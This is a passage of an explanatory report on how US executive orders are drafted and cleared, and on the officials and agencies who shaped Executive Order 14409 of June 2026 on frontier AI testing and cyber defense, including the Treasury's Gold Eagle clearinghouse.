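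OMB's general counsel normally manages the process. The lawyers there first ask whether the proposal should be an executive order. Late in the Carter administration, a White House aide sent OMB a draft that domestic policy adviser Stuart Eizenstat wanted the president to sign quickly. An OMB lawyer recorded telling the aide that it "doesn't look, smell, or read like an Executive order." OMB also edits drafts, and often removes passages in which a department tries to advertise its own importance.

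OMB then sends the draft to every agency and White House office that might be interested. Some object strongly, some support it, and some can't see why anyone wants it. Others try to find out who is behind the draft before deciding how hard to object. When OMB circulated an order on historic preservation in 2002, Commerce officials said unofficially that their economic development staff saw no need for it but that the department would go along if White House staff wanted it, according to OMB's handwritten notes. Written comments can therefore understate how much agencies disagree, especially when a draft has a powerful sponsor.

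OMB tries to get the agencies to agree on a text. It may edit the draft, or ask the office that proposed it to answer the criticism and then circulate a new version. OMB then writes a memo for the president that summarizes the order, reports the agencies' views and explains why any remaining objections should not stop it. By this stage OMB always recommends the order, though more strongly in some cases than in others.

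### The lawyers and the staff secretary

The attorney general leaves the review of form and legality to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office that interprets the law for the executive branch. Career lawyers who specialize in executive orders do the work, according to Executive Functions' *The Trump Executive Orders as “Radical Constitutionalism”*. The review of form covers style and whether the draft cites the right laws. Reviewing legality is much harder, because the lawyers must decide whether the president has the power the order relies on.

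Sally Yates, then acting attorney general, wrote in 2017 that OLC reviews only whether an order is "lawful on its face and properly drafted." An agency could still break the law while carrying out an order OLC has approved. OLC's memo can be a single sentence, though the one for Reagan's 1981 order on reviewing regulations ran to eighteen single-spaced pages.

OLC often has its main influence before it writes its memo. Charles Cooper, who led the office under Reagan, said that drafting usually doesn't begin until someone has identified the legal issues and thought them through. OLC's view also matters inside the government because the president's reading of the law binds the executive branch. Presidents usually delegate the authority to interpret the law to the attorney general, who by custom passes it to OLC, according to Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*.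 A department's lawyers therefore have little room to resist an order once OLC has approved it.

The White House counsel and the staff secretary also play important roles, although Kennedy's order does not mention them. The counsel advises the president on legal risk and often works on the wording with OLC before the formal review. The staff secretary, who controls the flow of paper to the president, sends a near-final text to senior White House staff, collects their comments and gives the president the finished version with a covering memo.

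The covering memo can matter a lot because the president may not have seen the text before. Law professor Tara Leigh Grove interviewed officials from four administrations, including Trump's first, and found that presidents usually see only the final draft, according to Notice & Comment's *The Role of Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration*. By then, staff have dropped some options.

After the signing, the White House sends the original to the Office of the Federal Register for publication. This takes at least a day and typically several, according to the Federal Register. The text becomes available for public inspection on the business day before publication, though the White House often posts it on its own website sooner.

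### The National Security Council route

Kennedy's rule covers executive orders and proclamations but not national security presidential memoranda (NSPMs), so nobody has to submit a draft NSPM to OMB first.

Trump set out the alternative in NSPM-1, signed on January 20, 2025. It divides the work among committees at different levels, according to the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). Policy coordination committees, made up mostly of assistant secretaries, do the daily work, and a member of the NSC staff chairs each one. The deputies committee brings together the second-ranking officials of the main departments. The national security adviser chairs the principals committee, which consists of cabinet-level officials. The president chairs the council itself, which sits above all these committees.

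The principals can settle a question themselves only by consensus, meaning that every voting official present supports the same option or abstains. If a voting official formally objects, the question goes up to the council, and the president can decide it despite the objection.

The council's members include the secretaries of the Treasury, state, defense, energy and the interior, and the attorney general. The director of national intelligence attends without a vote, so the Treasury secretary has a stronger formal position in the security route. The Commerce secretary, the NEC director, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director are not listed as members or regular attendees, so they need an invitation, even though Commerce and the NEC have major roles in AI policy.

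| Official | Role in clearing an executive order | Role in the NSC committees |
|---|---|---|
| OMB director | Runs clearance and can disapprove a draft | No listed seat; OMB's deputy director may attend deputies' meetings |
| Attorney general | Reviews form and legality and can disapprove | Member with a vote |
| Treasury secretary | Can comment when OMB circulates the draft | Member with a vote |
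| Commerce secretary | Can comment when OMB circulates the draft | Attends if invited |
| NEC director | Can comment when OMB circulates the draft | Attends if invited; can chair a principals' meeting if the national security adviser agrees |
| Director of national intelligence | Can comment when OMB circulates the draft | Attends without a vote |

The national security adviser has a lot of control over this process. The adviser sets the agenda for the principals and decides who attends, and can take "the need for secrecy" into account. Only the votes of officials who attend count toward consensus, so excluding someone removes a possible objection. An official who thinks the minutes are wrong has three business days to complain and can eventually appeal to the White House chief of staff.

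Officials can also use classification to limit how many people are involved. Dean Ball, who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that the government sometimes classifies information "to keep people out of the room." An agency whose staff lack the right clearances or a secure meeting room can't easily comment on a top secret draft.

On June 5, 2026, three days after the executive order on frontier AI, Trump signed NSPM-11 on the use of AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists 15 addressees, including the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director but not the Commerce secretary or the NEC director. The director of national intelligence, the defense secretary and the director of the National Security Agency are to write a joint strategy on AI risk. They must coordinate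 with the Treasury, among others, and submit the strategy to four White House officials, who do not include the NEC director, before publishing it. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex.

The list of addressees shows who has to carry out a directive, but not who commented on the draft. Security directives also don't always leave out Commerce. A week later, Trump addressed the next one, on protecting national security computer systems, to nearly the whole cabinet, according to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). Outsiders may not even know that a directive exists. The Federation of American Scientists' list of Trump's second-term memoranda gives no title or date for NSPM-6.

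The committees have also mattered less in practice than NSPM-1 suggests. Trump removed many NSC staff soon after returning to office, and most of those who remained had no part in key decisions, according to *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (Slattery, Pamuk and Landay, 2026). *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026) argues that the removals broke the system for coordinating security policy. Curlee is a former NSC official, so the view is informed but not neutral.

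Secretary of State Marco Rubio became acting national security adviser in spring 2025 and formally got the job in September 2026, according to *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* (Curtis, 2026). He therefore holds two of the council's seats and chairs the principals committee. Four anonymous sources told Slattery and colleagues that in mid-2026 he was moving his own aides into senior NSC posts. These appointments could restore some of the committees' influence, but would also make them more dependent on Rubio.

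### How often presidents write their own orders

Rudalevige's *By Executive Order* (2021) is the most detailed test of the common idea that presidents act alone when they make executive orders. He took a random sample of 544 of the nearly 5,850 orders issued from 1937 through 2004. Using OMB's files and other archives, he estimated how much of each order came from the agencies and how much from the president's own staff.

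Agencies did most of the drafting for about six in ten executive orders, according to Notice & Comment. They wrote nearly the whole text of 44 to 49 percent. Rosenblum explains in *Pluralizing the Executive* that Rudalevige compares the president to a company that can make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. White House staff can write the policy themselves, which gives them more control, or get it from an agency that already has the expertise.

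These numbers show that presidents need the bureaucracy, but not that the bureaucracy gets what it wants. The president appoints the department heads, and the White House may have requested a draft that an agency wrote. The sample also counts routine and major orders equally, though the White House is more likely to want control over the text of major ones.

The data are also more than twenty years old. Trump has used executive orders far more heavily in his second term than in his first, passing his first-term total when he signed the 221st, according to LexBlog. If his staff write more of these orders themselves, or give agencies less time to comment, Rudalevige's percentages may be too high for this administration.

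### How the White House wrote the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was a report, not an executive order, but two of the people responsible have publicly described how they wrote it. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), Kratsios, the science adviser, said officials had debated during the transition whether to write another AI strategy at all and decided they wanted actions. His office, OSTP, asked the public for ideas and received about 10,000 responses.

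Ball, then a senior policy adviser at OSTP, did most of the writing. He "held the pen," Washington's term for controlling the master copy. Agencies often ask for contradictory changes, and the person holding the pen has to choose between them. This gave Ball influence that OSTP does not formally have. He estimates that the office had only about 25 or 30 staff when he left.

Because the plan only made recommendations, Ball could design his own clearance process. He didn't want the whole government commenting on every page, partly because that would take longer and make leaks more likely, so he sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it, with the paragraph introducing them. He compared the result to 20 or even 40 separate clearance processes at once. Commerce saw nearly everything because its name came up so often. White House offices got the full text about a month before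 publication, while the agencies saw it only at the very end and could clear only their own parts.

The NEC had only a consulting role under Trump's January 2025 order, but as a White House office it had the complete plan for a month. A cabinet department with far more staff and legal authority might see only a few paragraphs until the last minute. This made it harder for departments to oppose the plan together or to notice when recommendations to different agencies conflicted.

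Ball estimated that by late April the text was about 75 percent similar to the published version. He spent the next two and a half months working with the agencies, partly on wording and partly on persuading their leaders to support it. He visited agencies in person and used AI to simulate their objections so that he could prepare answers. He said no agency leader complained to the West Wing about being surprised. This is Ball's own account, and the agencies might remember it differently.

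Ball had less freedom with the executive orders that accompanied the plan, because OSTP put them through formal interagency clearance. He said the process moved faster than under Biden. OSTP also inherited draft orders and other AI work by default when Rubio reorganized the NSC in late May 2025. Ball thought this made OSTP more powerful inside the White House but weaker with the departments, because a cabinet secretary finds it harder to resist when the NSC is also pushing.

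### Where a draft can stall or change

The orders in Rudalevige's sample took between one and 1,646 days to issue. The median was 33 days, but a few very slow orders raised the mean to 76 days.

President Clinton's 1997 order on protecting children from environmental hazards shows why clearing an order can take months. As Rudalevige recounts, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed it in August 1996 and sent OMB a draft the following January. Seventeen agencies and White House offices were involved. All the agencies said they supported protecting children, but many objected to how the order would do it. The Treasury was nervous, according to meeting notes, and the NEC and the Council of Economic Advisers were unenthusiastic even after the White House offices had supposedly settled their differences. EPA complained that the text was "weakened already." Clinton then asked for further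 changes to reduce the burden on agencies before signing the order in April.

Rudalevige found 237 proposed orders that no president issued. The most common reason was opposition within the bureaucracy, which accounted for 37.1 percent of them. His count includes only proposals that appear in OMB's files. An adviser who hears that the Treasury or the Pentagon will fight an idea may drop it before anyone writes a draft, so the total number of blocked orders is probably higher.

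An official who expects opposition to an order can try to leave reviewers no time to object. Reagan's staff kept his 1981 order on regulations within a small group, then sent it to the departments at about 8 p.m. on a Friday, with comments due by 11 a.m. on Monday, a federal holiday. When department lawyers came to the White House on Tuesday to discuss what they thought was a draft, they found Reagan's signature on the last page. Ball described a milder version of this tactic, in which he received memos with almost no background and had two hours to clear a recommendation.

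Cutting an agency out of the drafting can cause trouble later, because the agency may still have to carry out the order. *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* tracked 103 orders from 1988 to 2004 to see whether agencies issued a final regulation in response. Whether an agency had helped to write the order made little difference on its own. But agencies with more legal protection from presidential control were less likely to act on orders that others had written. Ball advised attaching a deadline to each instruction or, better still, scheduling an event at which the president would talk about the result.

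## Who shaped the June 2026 order on frontier AI?

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, twelve days after calling off a ceremony to sign almost the same text. The order directs agencies to strengthen their defenses against AI-assisted hacking. It also directs them to design a voluntary system through which developers could give the government early access to "covered frontier models," the order's term for models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.

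The press obtained and published the May draft, so anyone can compare the two versions. It is harder to tell who was responsible for them, because most accounts come from officials and industry figures who spoke anonymously, and some of them may have wanted to take credit or blame a rival.

### Hassett's comparison with new drugs

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) began talking to the large AI developers at the end of April, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on the wording and told officials what they would not accept. ONCD's lawyers asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements at the start of the meetings.

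One source said the draft never went through the interagency process. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that officials from several departments had spent weeks negotiating the language. Both accounts could be true, since the White House can negotiate with selected agencies without circulating a draft to all of them. In that case, some departments may have seen less of the text than the companies did.

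The plans became public on May 4, when the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an AI working group and, as one proposal, a government review of new models, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). On May 5 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

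Hassett went further on Fox Business on the morning of May 6. He said the White House was studying an order under which risky models would go through a process and be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug," according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, so the comparison implied licensing, under which a model may not be released without government permission.

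The technology industry spent most of a day worrying about this, according to Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess*. Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff, responded on X that the administration was not "in the business of picking winners and losers." Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, dates her post to May 6, while Raw Story puts it a day later.

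David Sacks, who had left as the president's AI adviser in March, also played down the idea. He told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, so the government should harden its systems now. He said that what American labs do was not the real issue. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted to "bring in a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs," according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*.

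Hassett's denial was narrower than it sounded. He ruled out a large new approval agency but not a requirement to show models to an existing one, and officials had been considering something similar. *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that on May 7 the White House had several drafts and had not decided which would go to the president. According to Mitchell's sources, one earlier draft would have required early government access to new models, and some officials wanted to make pre-release review a condition of government contracts. Hassett may have been describing a real option carelessly rather than inventing one.

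### Commerce or the intelligence agencies

Officials also disagreed about who should test the models. The Washington Post's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* described a dispute between Commerce officials and national security aides that one person called a "knife fight." ONCD had proposed a large evaluation center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

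Commerce officials argued that companies would be less willing to cooperate if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would distrust the results. Five major developers had already agreed to work with CAISI, which was some evidence for the first point. But Kahn pointed out that CAISI's experts may not have access to classified information, or the knowledge of advanced hacking that parts of the security agencies have. It would be hard to judge how much a model helps an attacker without knowing what the best attackers can already do.

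One person told Politico that industry officials had asked for the intelligence community to lead the reviews, so industry did not clearly favor Commerce either.

During this dispute, CAISI took down the page announcing its new agreements, days after posting it. A source told Axios that staff were told to remove it and given no explanation. The Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House, as Lawfare noted. Neither the White House nor Commerce would say on the record why the page was removed or whether the testing program was continuing. Removing a web page does not cancel an agreement, so the episode is better evidence of Commerce's weak position that month than of any change in the testing.

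The draft that reached Trump did not include the evaluation center that ONCD had wanted under the director of national intelligence. It gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the final say on which models count as covered frontier models, and gave Commerce's standards institute a consulting role. The NSA belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, so the security side still got control of the most important technical decision.

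The argument continued after the signing. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal also named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports.

### Bessent and Cairncross

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought the government was responding too slowly to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He was particularly unhappy with Cairncross, whom he considered slow to address the risks to infrastructure and the financial system. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) cites several officials and other people familiar with the dispute for this, all anonymous. The two men also disagreed about who was responsible for which parts of the work.

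Each had a reasonable claim to the subject because Mythos fell under both their mandates. Neither could give the other orders, so in practice the chief of staff or the president had to settle such questions.

Cairncross was in a weaker position in one respect, because he is a political operative, formerly chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee, and Politico had reported concerns that he lacked the technical skills for the job. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended his work to Mitchell and cited praise from executives at OpenAI and Microsoft. Both companies were negotiating with his office at the time, so they had a reason to speak well of him.

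The dispute continued after the order was issued and had deepened by mid-June, according to people who spoke to Axios, and Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, was planning to leave. But Bessent and Cairncross disagreed mostly about speed and responsibility, and when Trump refused to sign the draft, both worked to revive it.

### The canceled signing of May 21

Industry officials began receiving details of the order on the evening of Tuesday, May 19, according to *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026). On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It canceled the event about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying in, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

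*Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the cancellation. Sacks had taken part in a review of the order that week, and White House officials believed he would support it, but on Wednesday night he began raising objections. A senior White House official said Sacks called the president on Thursday morning "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it."

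Sacks reportedly made three arguments against the order to the White House: that companies were already cooperating, that federal review before release would slow them down and help China, and that a later government could make the voluntary system compulsory. The first is a weak reason to reject the order, since a voluntary framework would mostly have formalized existing cooperation. The third is harder to dismiss, because once agencies have a testing process and a list of covered models, a president who wants to make testing compulsory has much less left to set up.

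Frazier and Rozenshtein answered that scrapping the order would not keep the government out of model releases, because officials would still get access through back channels, on terms that varied from case to case. Kahn cited press reports that the White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also seem to have influenced Trump. Both spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The Washington Post reported that calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had changed the president's mind, but Musk wrote on X that this was false and that he still didn't know what was in the order, according to The Standard.

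Semafor reported that the industry's campaign succeeded because officials at the National Economic Council (NEC) and staff in Vice President JD Vance's office were sympathetic. Its sources, also anonymous, called these people accelerationists, meaning they want AI to develop as fast as possible with little regulation.

The industry was divided. OpenAI and Anthropic indicated support for a voluntary review, while other industry officials had asked the White House to cut the period for sharing new models from 90 days to 14. Companies had released six models in one recent three-month period, according to Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite. At that pace, a developer that took part for the full 90 days could fall a product cycle behind one that didn't take part.

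One industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should lead the work on security flaws, when CISA and Commerce's standards institute usually did it. The source also wondered whether sharing a model with Washington for up to 90 days would stop a company from letting allied governments run their own safety tests.

Several chief executives could not attend at such short notice, and four people familiar with the planning told Cai and colleagues that this also contributed to the delay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all planned to send less senior people.

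Trump said publicly that he "didn't like certain aspects of it," which he did not name, and that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Several outlets reported Sacks's call, though they may have relied on some of the same sources. It is less certain that the call caused the delay, because one of Axios' sources attributed the delay mainly to Trump's own dislike of regulation.

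That week, however, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative figures urged Trump to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. Kahn reported that a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release.

### The three camps

After the cancellation, two senior White House officials described three camps to Politico. Sacks and his allies wanted a hands-off approach to keep American companies ahead of China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his under secretary Emil Michael wanted "greater barriers" around models like Mythos, a phrase Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism* quotes from the Politico report. Wiles and Bessent took a middle position and wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models.

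The Pentagon camp also worried about China. One official called its members "AI hawks who are afraid of it" and said they wanted to keep the technology out of Chinese hands, according to The Daily Beast. They feared that a wide release would give China the most dangerous models, while Sacks feared that caution would let China catch up. Both fears are reasonable, so pointing to the threat from China could not settle the argument.

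The division into three camps is useful but oversimplified. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* reported that the Pentagon had taken "a back-seat role" in writing the order and that Michael cared more about getting the Pentagon early access to frontier models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had little involvement, partly because CAISI already gave him early access. One of the officials Politico cited placed Cairncross between Sacks and Hegseth, trying both to satisfy the industry and to protect the government.

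Hassett fits none of the camps well. He had made the most far-reaching public proposal of any senior official, while some of his own NEC colleagues reportedly helped stop a much milder order. The division into camps also came from White House officials, and calling Wiles and Bessent the middle camp makes their position sound like the natural compromise.

### From the cancellation to the signing

Politico published the seven-page draft on May 22 (Cai 2026, *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order*). One of the senior officials who described the camps insisted that Trump had only delayed the order, that the companies had all promised to take part, and that small changes might persuade him to sign it.

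Wiles took charge of the effort to revive the order, working with Bessent and Cairncross. Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI executives. Sacks kept arguing publicly that unnecessary regulation was the biggest threat to American innovation. Aides told WIRED that Trump was perhaps the biggest obstacle, and one official said that resolving the infighting mattered only if it got him to agree.

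Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped bring about the order by telling the administration that it could not delay forever, because their models would only become more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday, June 1, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Wiles and Bessent attended, and Sacks joined by phone. Trump decided that a 30-day window had enough industry support and approved the order that night. Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed the order that day without a ceremony.

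This timetable left the government's lawyers less than a day to review the final wording, though they would have had little new to read. Two officials told WIRED that the administration had made few substantive changes apart from shortening the window, and a comparison of the two texts supports their account.

### What changed between the draft and the order

The table compares the May draft in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* with the signed text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

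| Subject | May draft | Signed order, June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before other trusted partners get the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Disclaimer of mandatory licensing | Included | Included, in the same words |
| Models affected | Only "covered frontier models," above a classified threshold | The same |
| Who decides which models are covered | NSA director, after consulting others | The same |
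| Commerce's role in the testing framework | Director of the standards institute consulted | Commerce secretary consulted, through that director |
| Treasury's role | Forms a clearinghouse for software flaws; helps design the framework | The same |
| NEC's role | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The remaining differences are minor wording changes. In both versions, the access period ends when the developer plans to give the model to other "trusted partners," such as infrastructure companies, not when it releases the model to the public. Many press accounts described this as 90 or 30 days before public release, which could come later.

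Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the NEC's deputy director, pushed for the disclaimer, according to one source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. The disclaimer rules out reading the order's section on frontier models as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Axios also reported, citing one source, that Sacks had secured the 30-day window, the voluntary framework and the limit to advanced models.

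Only the 30-day window can have been conceded after May 21, because the other three concessions were already in the draft that Trump refused to sign. Sacks and Baasch may still have won those three earlier in May, when some officials wanted compulsory access, but it is impossible to tell from the two texts. If they did, it is odd that Sacks then objected to a draft containing so much of what he had asked for. He may have preferred no order at all and seen the concessions as a way to limit the harm from one.

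The change to Commerce's role was modest. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, lists it as the only notable difference besides the review window. Lutnick gained a formal place in the consultations, but the head of the standards institute was still expected to do the consulting.

### How binding was the May draft?

Press reports give two incompatible descriptions of the version Trump rejected. In one, the government would have compelled developers to cooperate. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reported, based on leaked accounts, that developers "could be forced to hand over" their models. After the signing, The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* said the earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, and Axios wrote that it had "stricter requirements."

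According to the other description, the draft was entirely voluntary. Politico's sources said so before the cancellation, and the leaked text confirms their account. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found that both versions disclaim licensing.

The voluntary account is much better supported. Politico identified the leaked draft as the text Trump was due to sign, and the final order is "nearly identical" to it, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The draft is dated only "May XX", so there is a small chance that Trump had a different version. Some reporters may have confused the draft with the earlier, compulsory proposals, or read "up to 90 days" as a requirement when it was a maximum.

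A voluntary program can still put pressure on companies, especially those that want federal contracts or need the government's goodwill. The industry feared that officials would use the order to make participation compulsory in practice, and the order's wording could not settle whether they would.

### Did the economic advisers win?

The Treasury clearly gained from the signed order. Trump put it in charge of forming the clearinghouse and listed it first among the three departments that design the testing framework. It kept both roles even though people in the industry had questioned its expertise. The NEC received no role in either version, and the security side kept the power to decide which models are covered.

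Many of the anonymous accounts suggest that Bessent won these roles by persuasion, but the order itself does not show this. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren suggests that the Treasury may have been one of the few places with enough staff and organization left to do the work after the government cut its cybersecurity workforce. CISA, the more obvious choice, had lost about a third of its staff since the start of Trump's second term. Both explanations could be correct.

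The economic advisers did not all want the same thing, which also weakens the claim that they won. Bessent worked to get the order signed. Baasch reportedly worked to limit what it could become, and unnamed NEC colleagues reportedly helped stop it in May. Hassett proposed something stronger than either version and then withdrew the proposal. Sacks held no economic post, but he made the economic case against the order more forcefully than anyone in the NEC did publicly.

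Observers also disagreed about who had won. WIRED called the signing a victory for Wiles, a political strategist rather than an economic official. The Wall Street Journal credited Bessent and Cairncross. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vance, wrote that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over delay but "lost the war." CSIS concluded that the accelerationists still dominated, because the administration had responded to Mythos with a voluntary program that might do little to change how developers already worked with the government.

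These verdicts differ mainly in what they compare the order with. The order was a success for opponents of regulation compared with the early May drafts, which had compulsory requirements, and a success for Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross compared with the cancellation, when many thought there would be no order at all. The second comparison rests on firmer evidence, because the cancellation and the signing are on the public record, while nobody has published the early May drafts.

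Bessent's side therefore got an order, but its opponents got most of what they wanted on how strict it should be. Bessent also needed Wiles, who had regular access to Trump and the authority to bring the officials together. Sacks could reach Trump too, and his call in May reportedly helped stop an order that officials had spent weeks negotiating.

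## How does the June 2026 order divide the work among agencies?

In Executive Order 14409, Trump gave most of the work to the security agencies and the Treasury. The Treasury leads one task alone and shares two more with the Pentagon and Homeland Security, while Commerce only has to be consulted. The order names neither the NEC nor the director of national intelligence, who took over the White House's AI task force four months later.

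### The tasks and deadlines

Section 1 gives the order's purpose. Section 2 covers the defense of computer systems, section 3 frontier models, and section 4 crime. Section 5 contains the usual closing clauses. The order uses "Department of War," the administration's name for the Defense Department.

| Clause | Task | Who leads | Whom the lead must consult | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Prioritize the defense of national security systems, such as classified networks | Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body | Nobody named | July 2 |
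| 2(b) | Prioritize the defense of the Pentagon's own systems | Defense secretary | Nobody named | July 2 |
| 2(c) | Issue binding directives to civilian agencies; expand AI-enabled defensive tools; help states, hospitals, banks and utilities get them | Homeland Security, through CISA | OMB director, national security adviser, national cyber director | July 2 |
| 2(d) | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National cyber director, Defense (through the NSA), Homeland Security (through CISA) | July 2 |
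| 2(e) | Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | OMB director | National cyber director and CISA director ("in coordination with") | July 2 |
| 2(f) | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | Office of Personnel Management | Nobody named | August 1 |
| 3(a) | Build classified benchmarks and a threshold for "covered frontier models" | Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | Chief of staff (through the national cyber director), science adviser, Commerce (through the head of NIST) | August 1 |
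| 3(a) | Make the covered-model determination | NSA director | National cyber director, science adviser, CISA director, other Pentagon officials | None of its own |
| 3(b) | Design a voluntary framework with developers | The same three departments as for the benchmarks | The same offices as for the benchmarks | August 1 |
| 4 | Prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for hacking and related crimes | Attorney general | Nobody named | None |

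An official who must consult another office has to ask for its views but doesn't need its agreement. The three departments that lead section 3 may also coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate," so they could invite the NEC but don't have to.

Trump did not put any of the three in charge of the others, so if the Treasury and the NSA disagree about the framework, someone in the White House has to settle it. Section 3 requires the three to consult the chief of staff "through the National Cyber Director," Sean Cairncross, who takes part in his own right in section 2.

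Trump could not add money, which only Congress can provide. The clause on grants only directs the budget office to look for existing programs that could fund the new purpose. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, reports that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget. The briefing also found it unclear who would pay for the tools that CISA was supposed to help states and local authorities obtain.

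The order gave CISA a large share of the work, but the agency was poorly equipped to do it. It had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that has often criticized the administration. The White House had also proposed cutting CISA's budget by another $700 million. CISA's directives to civilian agencies were due on July 2, but on July 29 the law firm K&L Gates was still advising clients to watch for them, which suggests that CISA had missed the deadline or had not made the directives public.

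The section on crime directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing existing federal laws on identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud when the offender uses AI to break into a computer. It creates no new offense.

### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The order gives the clearinghouse three jobs: to keep organizations from unknowingly duplicating each other's scans for software flaws, to find and confirm flaws, and to decide which ones to fix first and help distribute the patches.

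AI tools have made this more pressing because they find flaws faster than people can fix them. If ten banks scan the same open-source program, its maintainers may receive ten reports of one flaw, plus reports of flaws that don't exist. Many companies also use open-source code without tracking where they use it. After hackers exploited a flaw in the widely used logging tool Log4j in 2021, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected software, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

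The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, twelve days after the July 2 deadline. It may have existed by the deadline, because it had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws when it was announced, according to the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). The White House gave no starting date and no figures on how many flaws the clearinghouse had received or fixed, so outsiders can confirm that the Treasury formed it but can't judge how well it works.

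The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with help from CISA, the Pentagon and private companies. An anonymous senior White House official told reporters that closed models from the leading developers, including Anthropic's Mythos, would search for flaws. In April the Treasury was still seeking access to Mythos.

Gold Eagle depends partly on an older system, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). A new platform collects and sorts AI-generated reports of software flaws, then sends selected ones to VINCE, a website that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has run since 2020. Coordinators there privately tell the software's maker about the flaw so that it can write a fix before the flaw becomes public. CyberScoop reported that the university's platform was new, but K&L Gates gives a more detailed history, and CISA already used VINCE for its own disclosure program.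 The Treasury therefore did not have to build the whole system in six weeks.

The arrangement is still awkward because the Treasury leads a project that relies on the institute, a federally funded research center sponsored by the Pentagon. Such centers can work for other agencies only under limited conditions. By the end of July, the Treasury had not published guidance on how companies could take part, how it would keep reports confidential or how it would rank the flaws. Companies also had reason to worry about liability, because the main law protecting those that share such information was due to expire on September 30.

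The Congressional Research Service raised a different concern, that a government system holding details of unpatched flaws and unreleased models would be a valuable target for hackers. As more companies take part, the clearinghouse becomes more useful to defenders, but an intruder could also steal more from it.

### The classified threshold

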